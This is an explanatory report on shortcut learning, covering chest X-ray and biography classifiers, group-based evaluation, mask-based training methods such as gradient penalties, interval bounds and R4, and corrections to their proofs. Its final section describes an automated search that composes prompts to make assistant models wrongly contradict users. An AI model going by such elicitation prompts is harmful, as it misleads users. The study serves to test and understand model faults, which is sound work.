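# Extending shortcut-learning mitigation from image classifiers to large language models

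## What is shortcut learning, and what does a mask tell a model?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on input features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*, or spurious feature. A *core feature* is one on which a correct prediction should rest. Shortcut learning is also known, among other names, as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name rarely cite those who use another. The most direct remedies come from work on image classifiers. Large language models also learn shortcuts, and how to adapt the remedies to them is an open problem.

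The standard example comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients from the first two by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the X-rays, reached 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital from the X-ray for 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by a metal tag that technicians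 place in the corner of the picture.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause by building training sets that differed only in those rates. A stronger correlation between hospital and pneumonia raised the network's score on data from the two training hospitals and lowered it on data from Indiana. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on their data and 0.732 on Indiana's. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on their data and 0.641 on Indiana's.

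Other chest X-ray studies support this. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. More recent models still use shortcuts. In the tests of *RoentMod* (2025), adding the signs of one disease to a healthy X-ray changed every model's predictions for unrelated diseases as well.

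In text, a shortcut can be part of the meaning, such as a person's gender. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, cut the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. For a surgeon, the core features include a medical degree or a list of operations performed. Gender is the shortcut, because only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set were women. The simplest classifier, which registers only which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. That gap alone does not prove reliance on gender, since men and women may specialise in different fields or describe themselves differently. But removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she", with no other edits, changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions, depending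 on the classifier.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For a classifier, this is usually the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for input x. The loss does not depend on how the model arrives at that probability. If the hospital tag and the state of the lungs predict pneumonia equally well in the training data, a model that uses the tag has the same loss as one that uses the lungs.

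Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape solves the task, but so does location, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects appeared in other positions. All three rules work on pictures like the training ones, so telling them apart requires *out-of-distribution* data, which comes from a source where the correlations differ. People decide that shape is the right rule, and the labels do not record that decision.

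Often the two features are not even equal competitors, because the shortcut is simpler. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. In their account a learner picks the model with the smallest total cost

cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut model has L = 200 and D = 0.30, and a core-feature model L = 2,000 and D = 0.05. At 1,000 examples the shortcut is far cheaper, 500 bits against 2,050. At 10,000 examples the core feature wins, 2,500 against 3,200. The switch comes at 7,200. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, real networks changed features along the path that the theory predicts.

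More data does not necessarily cure the problem. In the same theory, a second switch occurs when a learner has enough data to use complicated cues that reveal where an example came from, and these cues may fail in a new place. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also shows that when a spurious feature is common enough and stronger than the core feature, a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training.

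### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary test data usually share the correlations of the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut can still get a good average score. The usual check is to split the examples into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Here is an invented example with two pneumonia classifiers and 1,000 test images, in which a hospital tag usually appears with disease.

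| Group | Images | Model relying on the tag | Model relying on the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Healthy, tag | 50 | 44% | 90% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 50 | 40% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | **92.4%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **40%** | **90%** |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups. The tag model has the higher average accuracy of the two models, but it misses most of the sick patients who have no tag. The average in the table weights each group by its size. Some papers weight every group equally, which would give the tag model an average of 70%.

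The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be this wide in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A normally trained network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

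Group labels can also guide training. Sagawa and colleagues used them to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With standard settings, this did not improve worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs, because the network memorised the few training examples that didn't fit the shortcut. Stopping training early raised that accuracy to 88.3%.

### What a mask adds to a label

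A *mask* marks parts of a training example, whereas a group label places the whole example in a category. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) adds a mask to each training example, so the pair (x, y) becomes a triplet (x, y, m). The mask is a grid of the same shape as the input, with a 1 wherever the input is irrelevant to the label and a 0 everywhere else. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the label is a single yes or no, while the mask has 50,176 entries, with ones over the hospital tag and zeros over everything else, including the lungs. A training procedure can multiply any per-pixel quantity, such as the model's sensitivity to each pixel, by the mask and so penalise only the marked pixels.

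Each example needs its own mask, rather than one mask shared by all, because a shortcut can appear in different places. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test.

That dataset also shows that masks can help where group labels can't. In training, the shade always matched the digit, so the groups that would expose the shortcut were empty, and a method that gives extra weight to those groups would have had no examples to weight. Ross and colleagues could still use masks to steer the network away from the square. The real COVID datasets that DeGrave and colleagues examined came close to this situation, since all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from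 another.

Masks require someone to know where the shortcut is. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) concede in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that drawing masks by hand can be impractical, though software can often do it when the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognise. The hospital tag is easy to recognise, but other signs of the hospital may not be. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% confidence. A mask over the tag would leave most of that information in place.

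Unlike a mask, a group label doesn't need to specify where the shortcut appears in the input. We can label a biography "female surgeon" even if no one can say which words convey that the surgeon is a woman.

### How a language model represents text

A language model's software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training. Leaving aside its position in the text, the word "operation" has the same embedding in a surgeon's biography as in a general's. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "operation" differs between the two biographies because the surrounding words have changed it. These internal vectors are the model's *representations*. The model uses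 those from the last layer to compute its output, which may be a category or a probability for each possible next token.

Developers usually train such a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then continues training for a particular purpose on a smaller set of examples, such as biographies labeled with their occupations. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) traces shortcuts to both stages. The fine-tuning data may contain the misleading correlation, but pretraining affects how readily the model relies on it. The paper cites a comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, two similar models that were pretrained differently, in which RoBERTa was about 20% more accurate on a test designed to expose shortcuts.

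### The open problem

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) improved on earlier mask-based training for images and tested its method on one text dataset, using BERT. It concluded that progress on large language models will require "scalable methods" that account for semantic understanding and for "the structure encoded in learned representations". Scalability matters because BERT is tiny by current standards, and a training method that is practical for it may take too much compute for a model thousands of times larger.

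*Semantic understanding* matters because a mask on text marks tokens, while the shortcut may be what the tokens mean. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, the best classifier scored 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" still revealed gender, and so many others correlate slightly with it that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all. The occupation classifier also put more weight on "women" after the explicit words were deleted. A method that accounts for meaning would have to reduce the model's reliance on gender however a text conveys it.

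The demand about *structure* concerns what happens after the words enter the model. Training gives related words related vectors, so what a model learns about one word affects how it responds to others. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw this when they tested the classifier trained without gendered pronouns on biographies that contained them. Although "she" never appeared in the biographies it was trained on, the classifier gave the word much more weight than a classifier trained on the full texts did. They attributed this to the embeddings, which already related "she" to words the classifier had learned to use. There is also no obvious single place inside a network to intervene. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning in image networks is spread across all the layers, with most of the encoding of the spurious feature happening in the early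 layers and most of the forgetting of the core feature in the later ones. If language models are similar, a method that acts only on the input or on one layer will miss part of the problem.

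## How do mask-based methods work on images?

Mask-based methods penalise a model for depending on the masked pixels, and they differ in how they measure that dependence. In 2017 Ross and colleagues used the gradient at each training image. In 2023 Heo and colleagues used the model's error when the masked pixels change. In 2025 Ghitu and colleagues used the gradient again, but measured it across a range of changes to those pixels.

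### The gradient penalty

A model's *input gradient* has one number per pixel: the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. A *gradient penalty* shrinks these numbers wherever the mask has a 1. For one training example, Ross and colleagues minimise

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ)² + β · Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary loss for image x with label y. In the second term, xᵢ is pixel i, mᵢ is its mask entry, and F is the sum of log p(k | x) over all classes k. A pixel with mᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The third term is *weight decay*, a standard penalty that keeps the parameters θⱼ small so that the output varies less sharply with the input, and β sets its strength.

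Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels because a model should have small gradients everywhere when an image is far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels because human masks may be imprecise, and a penalty discourages the model from using a wrongly marked pixel without preventing it.

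Choosing λ is difficult because the usual guide is accuracy on held-out data from the same source, and relying on the shortcut also raises that accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In most of their experiments, this meant λ = 1,000.

The method worked on Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. Masking the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same accuracy the network design reaches on ordinary digits. The method also worked on a toy dataset of 5-by-5 images, where two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or the three top-middle pixels had different colours. Networks trained without masks learned the corner rule every time. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty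 masks were enough when every training batch included the masked examples.

### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The gradient describes the model only in the immediate surroundings of a training image. Suppose a model computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²

where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the masked shortcut. The gradient in x₂ is 2x₂, which is zero at x₂ = 0. If x₂ is 0 in all the training examples, the penalty is zero as well. Yet moving x₂ to 3 raises the output by 9.

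More variety in the training data does not remove the problem. The squares in Decoy MNIST come in ten shades, 25 grey levels apart. A staircase function that is flat at each shade and rises between them has zero gradient at every training image, but its value still identifies the digit. A network can learn such a function only if its output can bend sharply enough, so weight decay affects whether the penalty works.

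Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes this dependence on smoothness for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data. A Gaussian process has a *length scale* for each input, which is roughly how far that input must move before the function's value can change much. Long length scales mean smooth functions. The theorem assumes that the gradient in x₂ is exactly zero at every training example, which is the best result the penalty could achieve. It then states that

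f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Here δ is a change in the shortcut, r is the expected value of 1/(length scale)², and Θ(…) means a quantity of that order of magnitude. The output still changes with the shortcut unless r is close to zero, which requires a very smooth model.

As stated, the inequality cannot hold for every dataset. Flipping the sign of all the training labels reverses the sign of the fitted function, and so of the change on the left-hand side, but a quantity and its negative cannot both exceed the same positive number. The error in the proof is that it multiplies inequalities by coefficients that may be negative. The theorem is safer to read as an argument about how the change scales with r.

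Heo and colleagues also showed this experimentally. They trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. A network that ignores this coordinate has a vertical decision boundary. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was vertical near each training point and curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay straightened it. But weight decay does not use the mask, so it also weakens the model's response to core features.

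### Training on changed pixels

If the masked pixels really are irrelevant, changing them should not affect the answer. Heo and colleagues turned this into *robustness-based training*, with the loss

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y), where the maximum is over all ε with |εᵢ| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, and ε is a list of changes, one per pixel. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so only the masked pixels change. No pixel may change by more than κ, and α weights the new term. The model has to give the right answer under the most damaging permitted change. For f = x₁ + x₂² with κ = 3, the maximum is taken over a range that includes x₂ = 3, where the model's reliance on the shortcut is obvious.

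Finding the true maximum is impractical for a real network, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes. The first, *Avg-Ex*, adds random noise to the masked pixels several times and averages the loss. The second, *PGD-Ex*, searches for a damaging change by projected gradient descent, a method from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). It changes the masked pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has changed by more than κ back to that limit, and repeats. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can miss the most damaging change, so PGD-Ex may underestimate the maximum.

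*IBP-Ex* overestimates it instead, by *interval bound propagation*. This method replaces each masked pixel with the range from xᵢ − κ to xᵢ + κ and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every possible result. A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ = 0.5, let the masked input x₂ lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and let the network have two hidden units and an output:

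- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0.2 and 1
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0.5 and 1.3
- f = h₁ + h₂, which by adding the ranges lies between 0.7 and 2.3

The guarantee is valid but loose, because x₂ cancels out in this network and f is exactly 1.5 for every value of x₂. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation because it treats h₁ and h₂ as varying independently. In a classifier, the procedure gives a range for each class's score. IBP-Ex then computes the loss using the lowest score in the range for the correct class and the highest for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest with these values, no permitted change to the masked pixels can make the model misclassify the example.

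The bounds get looser with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks of fewer than four layers. On such networks, it takes relatively little compute. In their timings on skin images, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as plain training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 4.9 times for PGD-Ex.

Their Theorem 2 supports robustness-based training in the same Gaussian-process setting:

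|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2 · C · r · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ

An input is *covered* if the trained model has a very low loss on it. C is the largest distance, along the shortcut's axis, from any input to the nearest covered one. δₘₐₓ is the largest such distance to a training example, fₘₐₓ is the function's largest value, and r is as before. Better robustness training makes C smaller, which lowers the bound without having to reduce r by smoothing. This proof also ignores the signs of some coefficients, but its idea is sound. If two inputs differ only in the shortcut and the model is nearly right on both, its outputs must nearly agree.

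### When there are many irrelevant features

Robustness-based training has trouble when a large part of the input is irrelevant. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues demonstrates this with a linear model that predicts a number y from D + 1 inputs. The first D inputs are irrelevant, and in the training data each is an exact copy of y. The last input is the core feature, which equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input, which turns the perfect copies into noisy ones. The best linear prediction weights each input by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are

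each irrelevant feature: 1/(D + K)
the core feature: K/(D + K)

With D = 9 and K = 1, the core feature and each of the nine irrelevant features get a weight of 0.1, so the irrelevant features together keep 0.9 of the weight. Averaging nine noisy copies cancels most of the noise, and the average predicts y better than the core feature does.

The proof assumes that the noise is independent across features. A worst-case change would push all nine copies in the same direction, so averaging would not help. In practice, PGD-Ex's search and IBP-Ex's bounds approximate the maximum less well as the number of masked pixels grows, so Heo and colleagues added the gradient penalty to the robustness loss.

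They tested the combination on two real datasets and a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the label-revealing colour fills half the image and appears on either side of the digit. One real dataset contains photographs of plant leaves, on which models had learned to detect disease from the nutrient solution in the background. The other, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign cases and none of the cancers have a colourful patch beside the lesion. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

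| Training method | Decoy-MNIST, half image | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Group labels (worst-group loss) | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

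On Decoy-MNIST, combining the gradient penalty with IBP-Ex worked far better than using either alone. Gradient measurements on the training images suggest why. The penalty shrank the gradients on both the decoy and the digit. The typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the digit's. IBP-Ex preserved the digit's gradient but did not fully suppress the decoy's, which was a twentieth of the digit's but still large in absolute terms, at 6.7.

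The combined result also depended on the size of the permitted changes. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 86% and 96% with κ between 1 and 5 and λ between 0.1 and 5, but fell to 30% with κ = 0.1.

The gains on ISIC were smaller. Compared with plain training, PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%, which the table doesn't show. A model that has learned "patch means benign" tends to call lesions without a patch cancerous, so it catches many cancers for the wrong reason. Accuracy on cancers fell without this shortcut because the network had learned little else.

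The shortcut was also not entirely gone. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with the average colour, accuracy on those benign images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex. These figures varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 17 points. Still, the drops illustrate that a model insensitive to limited pixel changes may still be sensitive to the removal of the whole object.

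The plant results also depend on what replaces the background in the test images. The figures in the table are for a constant colour. With strong random noise instead, worst-group accuracy was 50.8% for PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty, 34.8% for the penalty alone and 22.0% for plain training.

The results in the table come from small networks, which were convolutional for the plant and skin images and fully connected for the digits. Heo and colleagues also tried a small vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images. On Decoy-MNIST, PGD-Ex raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy from 8.1% to 37.4%, and a penalty on its attention maps brought it only to 39.4%.

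### Unstable gradients

The gradient at a single point can also be very sensitive to small changes in the image. Researchers often use the input gradient to explain a prediction, taking large entries to mark the pixels that mattered. But *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) cites earlier experiments in which imperceptible changes to an image moved the apparent importance to arbitrary pixels. A gradient penalty may therefore be shrinking a value that would be quite different for an almost identical image.

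Wicker and colleagues measure this instability by the gradient's *fragility*, which is the difference, for each pixel, between the largest and smallest values the gradient takes over a permitted range of inputs. They bound it by carrying intervals through the network forward and then backward. The forward pass gives a range for every unit, as in the example above. The backward pass computes the gradient by multiplying weights and the units' slopes, using the range of slopes each unit could have. The resulting bounds always contain every gradient that the permitted inputs can produce, but they are usually wider than the true range. The whole computation takes about as much work as four forward passes.

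Their method can also reduce fragility during training. In a two-dimensional example, training over larger and larger ranges straightened the decision boundary until the classifier was linear. Linearity would severely restrict core features, which is a good reason to apply the requirement only where the mask has a 1.

### R4: a small gradient over a whole neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues did this in a method they call R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss is

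loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, where the maximum is over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

Here ∇f is the input gradient, ξ is a change to the input of size at most ε (a single number in this formula), and the double bars denote the length of a vector. R4 penalises the model's sensitivity to the masked pixels at the point near the training image where that sensitivity is greatest. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂² and x₂ is masked, the ordinary gradient penalty is zero at x₂ = 0. With ε = 1, R4 instead penalises the gradient of 2 at the edge of the neighbourhood.

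This maximum is intractable too, and the three approximations resemble those of Heo and colleagues. *Rand-R4* samples random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst one. *Adv-R4* searches step by step, as PGD-Ex does, but for a large change in the gradient rather than in the loss. *Cert-R4* uses the interval bounds on the gradient from Wicker and colleagues. The random and adversarial versions can miss the worst change, while the certified version gives an upper bound on the maximum that may be too high.

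There is a mismatch between the loss and these algorithms. The loss contains the *size* of the masked gradient, but the formulas for all three approximations maximise its *change*, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖, where x′ is the altered image. The difference matters for a model such as f = x₁ + 5x₂. Its gradient in x₂ is 5 everywhere, so the change is zero, and a penalty on the change alone would let the model rely on the shortcut for free. Adv-R4 can avoid this if it penalises the gradient's size at the point its search finds. For Rand-R4 and Cert-R4, the remedy is to keep the ordinary gradient penalty as well, since

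size at x′ ≤ size at x + change between x and x′

This fits Ghitu and colleagues' stated aim of reducing the gradient penalty and the fragility together. But it contradicts their remark that a small certified value is enough to show that the prediction will not change.

### Does the theory explain the advantage?

Suppose that training succeeds, and the masked gradient is no larger than some δ* anywhere in the neighbourhood. Ghitu and colleagues want to conclude that the output barely changes when the masked pixels do. Their proof approximates f by its gradient plus a second-order term, which involves the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how fast the gradient itself changes. They then assert that a bound on the gradient is also a bound on the Hessian, and obtain

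|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ* · ε · (1 + ε/2)

The step about the Hessian is false because a function can have small slopes that change quickly. For example, f = 0.001 · sin(100x₂) has gradient 0.1 · cos(100x₂), which never exceeds 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 10.

The conclusion survives, because the mean value theorem gives it without the Hessian. If f is differentiable, then somewhere on the straight line from x to x′ there is a point c at which

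f(x′) − f(x) = ∇f(c) · (x′ − x)

x and x′ differ only in the masked pixels, so only the masked part of the gradient contributes to f(x′) − f(x). Since c is inside the neighbourhood, that part is at most δ* at c. Therefore |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ* · ε, which is tighter than the published bound.

The correction weakens the case that Ghitu and colleagues make against the earlier method. They argue that IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty overlooks the second-order term, but IBP-Ex bounds the output itself over the whole neighbourhood, and that bound already includes effects of every order. They also compare the methods on a linear model with k irrelevant features, where their bound on the irrelevant weights grows with √k for IBP-Ex but not for R4. The √k comes from changing one feature at a time. Heo and colleagues' training lets all the features change together, which removes the factor.

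Interval arithmetic may offer a better explanation. In the small network above, the interval for the output ran from 0.7 to 2.3 although the output was constant. Over the same range, both hidden units stay active, so their slopes are exactly 1 and the backward pass gives a gradient in x₂ of −1 + 1 = 0. The cancellation therefore shows up in the bound on the gradient but not in the bound on the output. This advantage shrinks once the range is wide enough for units to switch on and off, and the explanation has not been tested on real networks.

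### Results of R4 on images

Ghitu and colleagues used the original Decoy MNIST, with a small square in the corner, so their figures can't be compared with those for the half-image version. They also made *Decoy DERM*, which puts coloured corner patches on medical images of skin. The table again gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST, corner | Decoy DERM | Plant | ISIC |
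|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.4 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 78.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

Cert-R4 is clearly ahead on Decoy MNIST, where its results barely varied between runs. The evidence from the real photographs is less clear. On ISIC, Cert-R4's standard deviation was 9.2 points, so its 0.6-point lead over the earlier combination means little, and Rand-R4, the simple random version, scored highest. On the plant images, Rand-R4 had a standard deviation of 29 points.

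Fragility measurements show more directly what happened inside the networks. On Decoy DERM, the gradient penalty left fragility nearly the same for the masked pixels (about 5,760) as for the rest (about 5,810). With Cert-R4, it was 1.3 for the masked pixels and 454 for the rest. Cert-R4 is the only method that trains on this kind of bound, so its low masked figure is expected. The large gap between the two regions is more informative, because indiscriminate smoothing would have made both figures low. The gradient penalty seems to have smoothed indiscriminately on ISIC, where both figures were about 0.002.

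In a larger test, Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard pretrained image network, on photographs with masks for core and spurious regions. They measured relative core sensitivity, which compares the damage from noise in the core region with the damage from noise elsewhere, on a scale where 100 is best. Plain training scored 48.5, the gradient penalty 51.6 and Adv-R4 68.5. Adv-R4 kept the plain model's 99.1% accuracy, while the gradient penalty lowered it by over three points. They report no Cert-R4 result for this network. Interval bounds become too wide to be useful in large architectures, and even in small ones Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers from the one they had tuned for.

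### Few masks and faulty masks

Masks are expensive, so Ghitu and colleagues tested what happens when most of them are missing. They first removed masks from Decoy MNIST without changing any other setting. For every method that used weight decay, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, however few masks remained. Changing the weight decay, however, changed the accuracy a great deal. This suggests that smoothing produced much of the improvement that earlier researchers credited to the masks. The result also agrees with the main message of Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1.

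When the weight decay was then reduced in proportion to the number of masks, the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex now deteriorated rapidly as masks disappeared, while Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up better. Cert-R4, which used no weight decay on this dataset, kept its accuracy until no masks were left. When training data and masks shrank together, Cert-R4 lost less than ten points on both decoy datasets. The paper concludes that masks on 20% of the examples can be enough.

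Wrong masks did more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues enlarged the masks, shrank them, shifted them slightly, or moved them far from the shortcut. Enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask covers core features and trains the model to ignore them. Shrinking them had very little effect. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. They advise improving the quality of masks before adding more. An annotator who is unsure where the shortcut ends should draw the mask too small rather than too large.

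The four kinds of damage all concern a single known shortcut. If there are several shortcuts and the masks cover only some, the model may rely more on the others. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a problem for whoever identifies the shortcuts.

### Image methods in 2026

Researchers still use input gradients for this purpose. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses them when training on synthetic images and extends the approach to tasks with many classes. But much recent work concerns where the masks come from. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which steers vision transformers away from spurious features, says that models trained on both images and text are rapidly removing the need for people to draw masks.

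Automatic masks do not always help. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides pictures into regions. They trained the classifier to match the mask with its Grad-CAM map, a coarse map of which parts of the image matter to the classifier, computed from the activity in one of its layers. On four collections of photographs known together as VLCS, the automatic masks lowered accuracy every time, from 80.3% to 77.7% in one case and by much smaller amounts in others. On wildlife photographs from four locations, they raised accuracy at two and lowered it at two. Segment Anything finds objects and surfaces without any information about the task, and it sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the animal.

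Hong and colleagues' own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks. This network learns to select a region that makes the classifier confident in the right label when given only that region, and unconfident when given only the rest of the image. Training alternates between the two networks. Hong and colleagues trained on each VLCS collection and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of the twelve pairings, but did worse than plain training in the other four. If the classifier already relies on a shortcut, it will be confident when given the shortcut, so the mask network may mark the shortcut as relevant. Masks learned from the labels also lack the additional information that human masks provide.

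Bounding boxes are much cheaper to obtain than exact outlines, as Rao (2023) notes in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, but in medical images a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) warns that a model trained to find evidence throughout the box would learn to use the healthy tissue too. Its training method therefore uses only the strongest parts of the importance map, and compares each disease's map only with the boxes for that disease.

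Training may also improve the map of importance without changing what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines this with small objects on photographic backgrounds and three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in a corner, the type of background, and a colour cast over the entire image. Each shortcut matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and is random with respect to the label in the test images. A mask can cover the square exactly and, with more work, the background. The colour cast affects every pixel, including the object's, so a mask that covered all of it would also cover the core features.

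## Do large language models still learn shortcuts, and what kinds?

Large language models still learn shortcuts, including models that were among the most capable in late 2025. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

They attribute such errors to *post-training*, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for these stages, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting a user's mistakes. If the prompts in a dataset share an incidental feature, such as a particular phrasing, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

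Murray and colleagues looked for these errors with an automated search. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as being in Russian, and another scores the replies for a chosen fault. The next round is then more likely to use features from the high-scoring prompts. In the search for replies that wrongly contradict the user, 52% of the final prompts produced the fault in Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 12% in Gemini 3. Ordinary users would see the fault less often, because the search selects for prompts that cause it. But failure rates fell only slightly when the researchers rephrased each of the top prompts in 20 ways.

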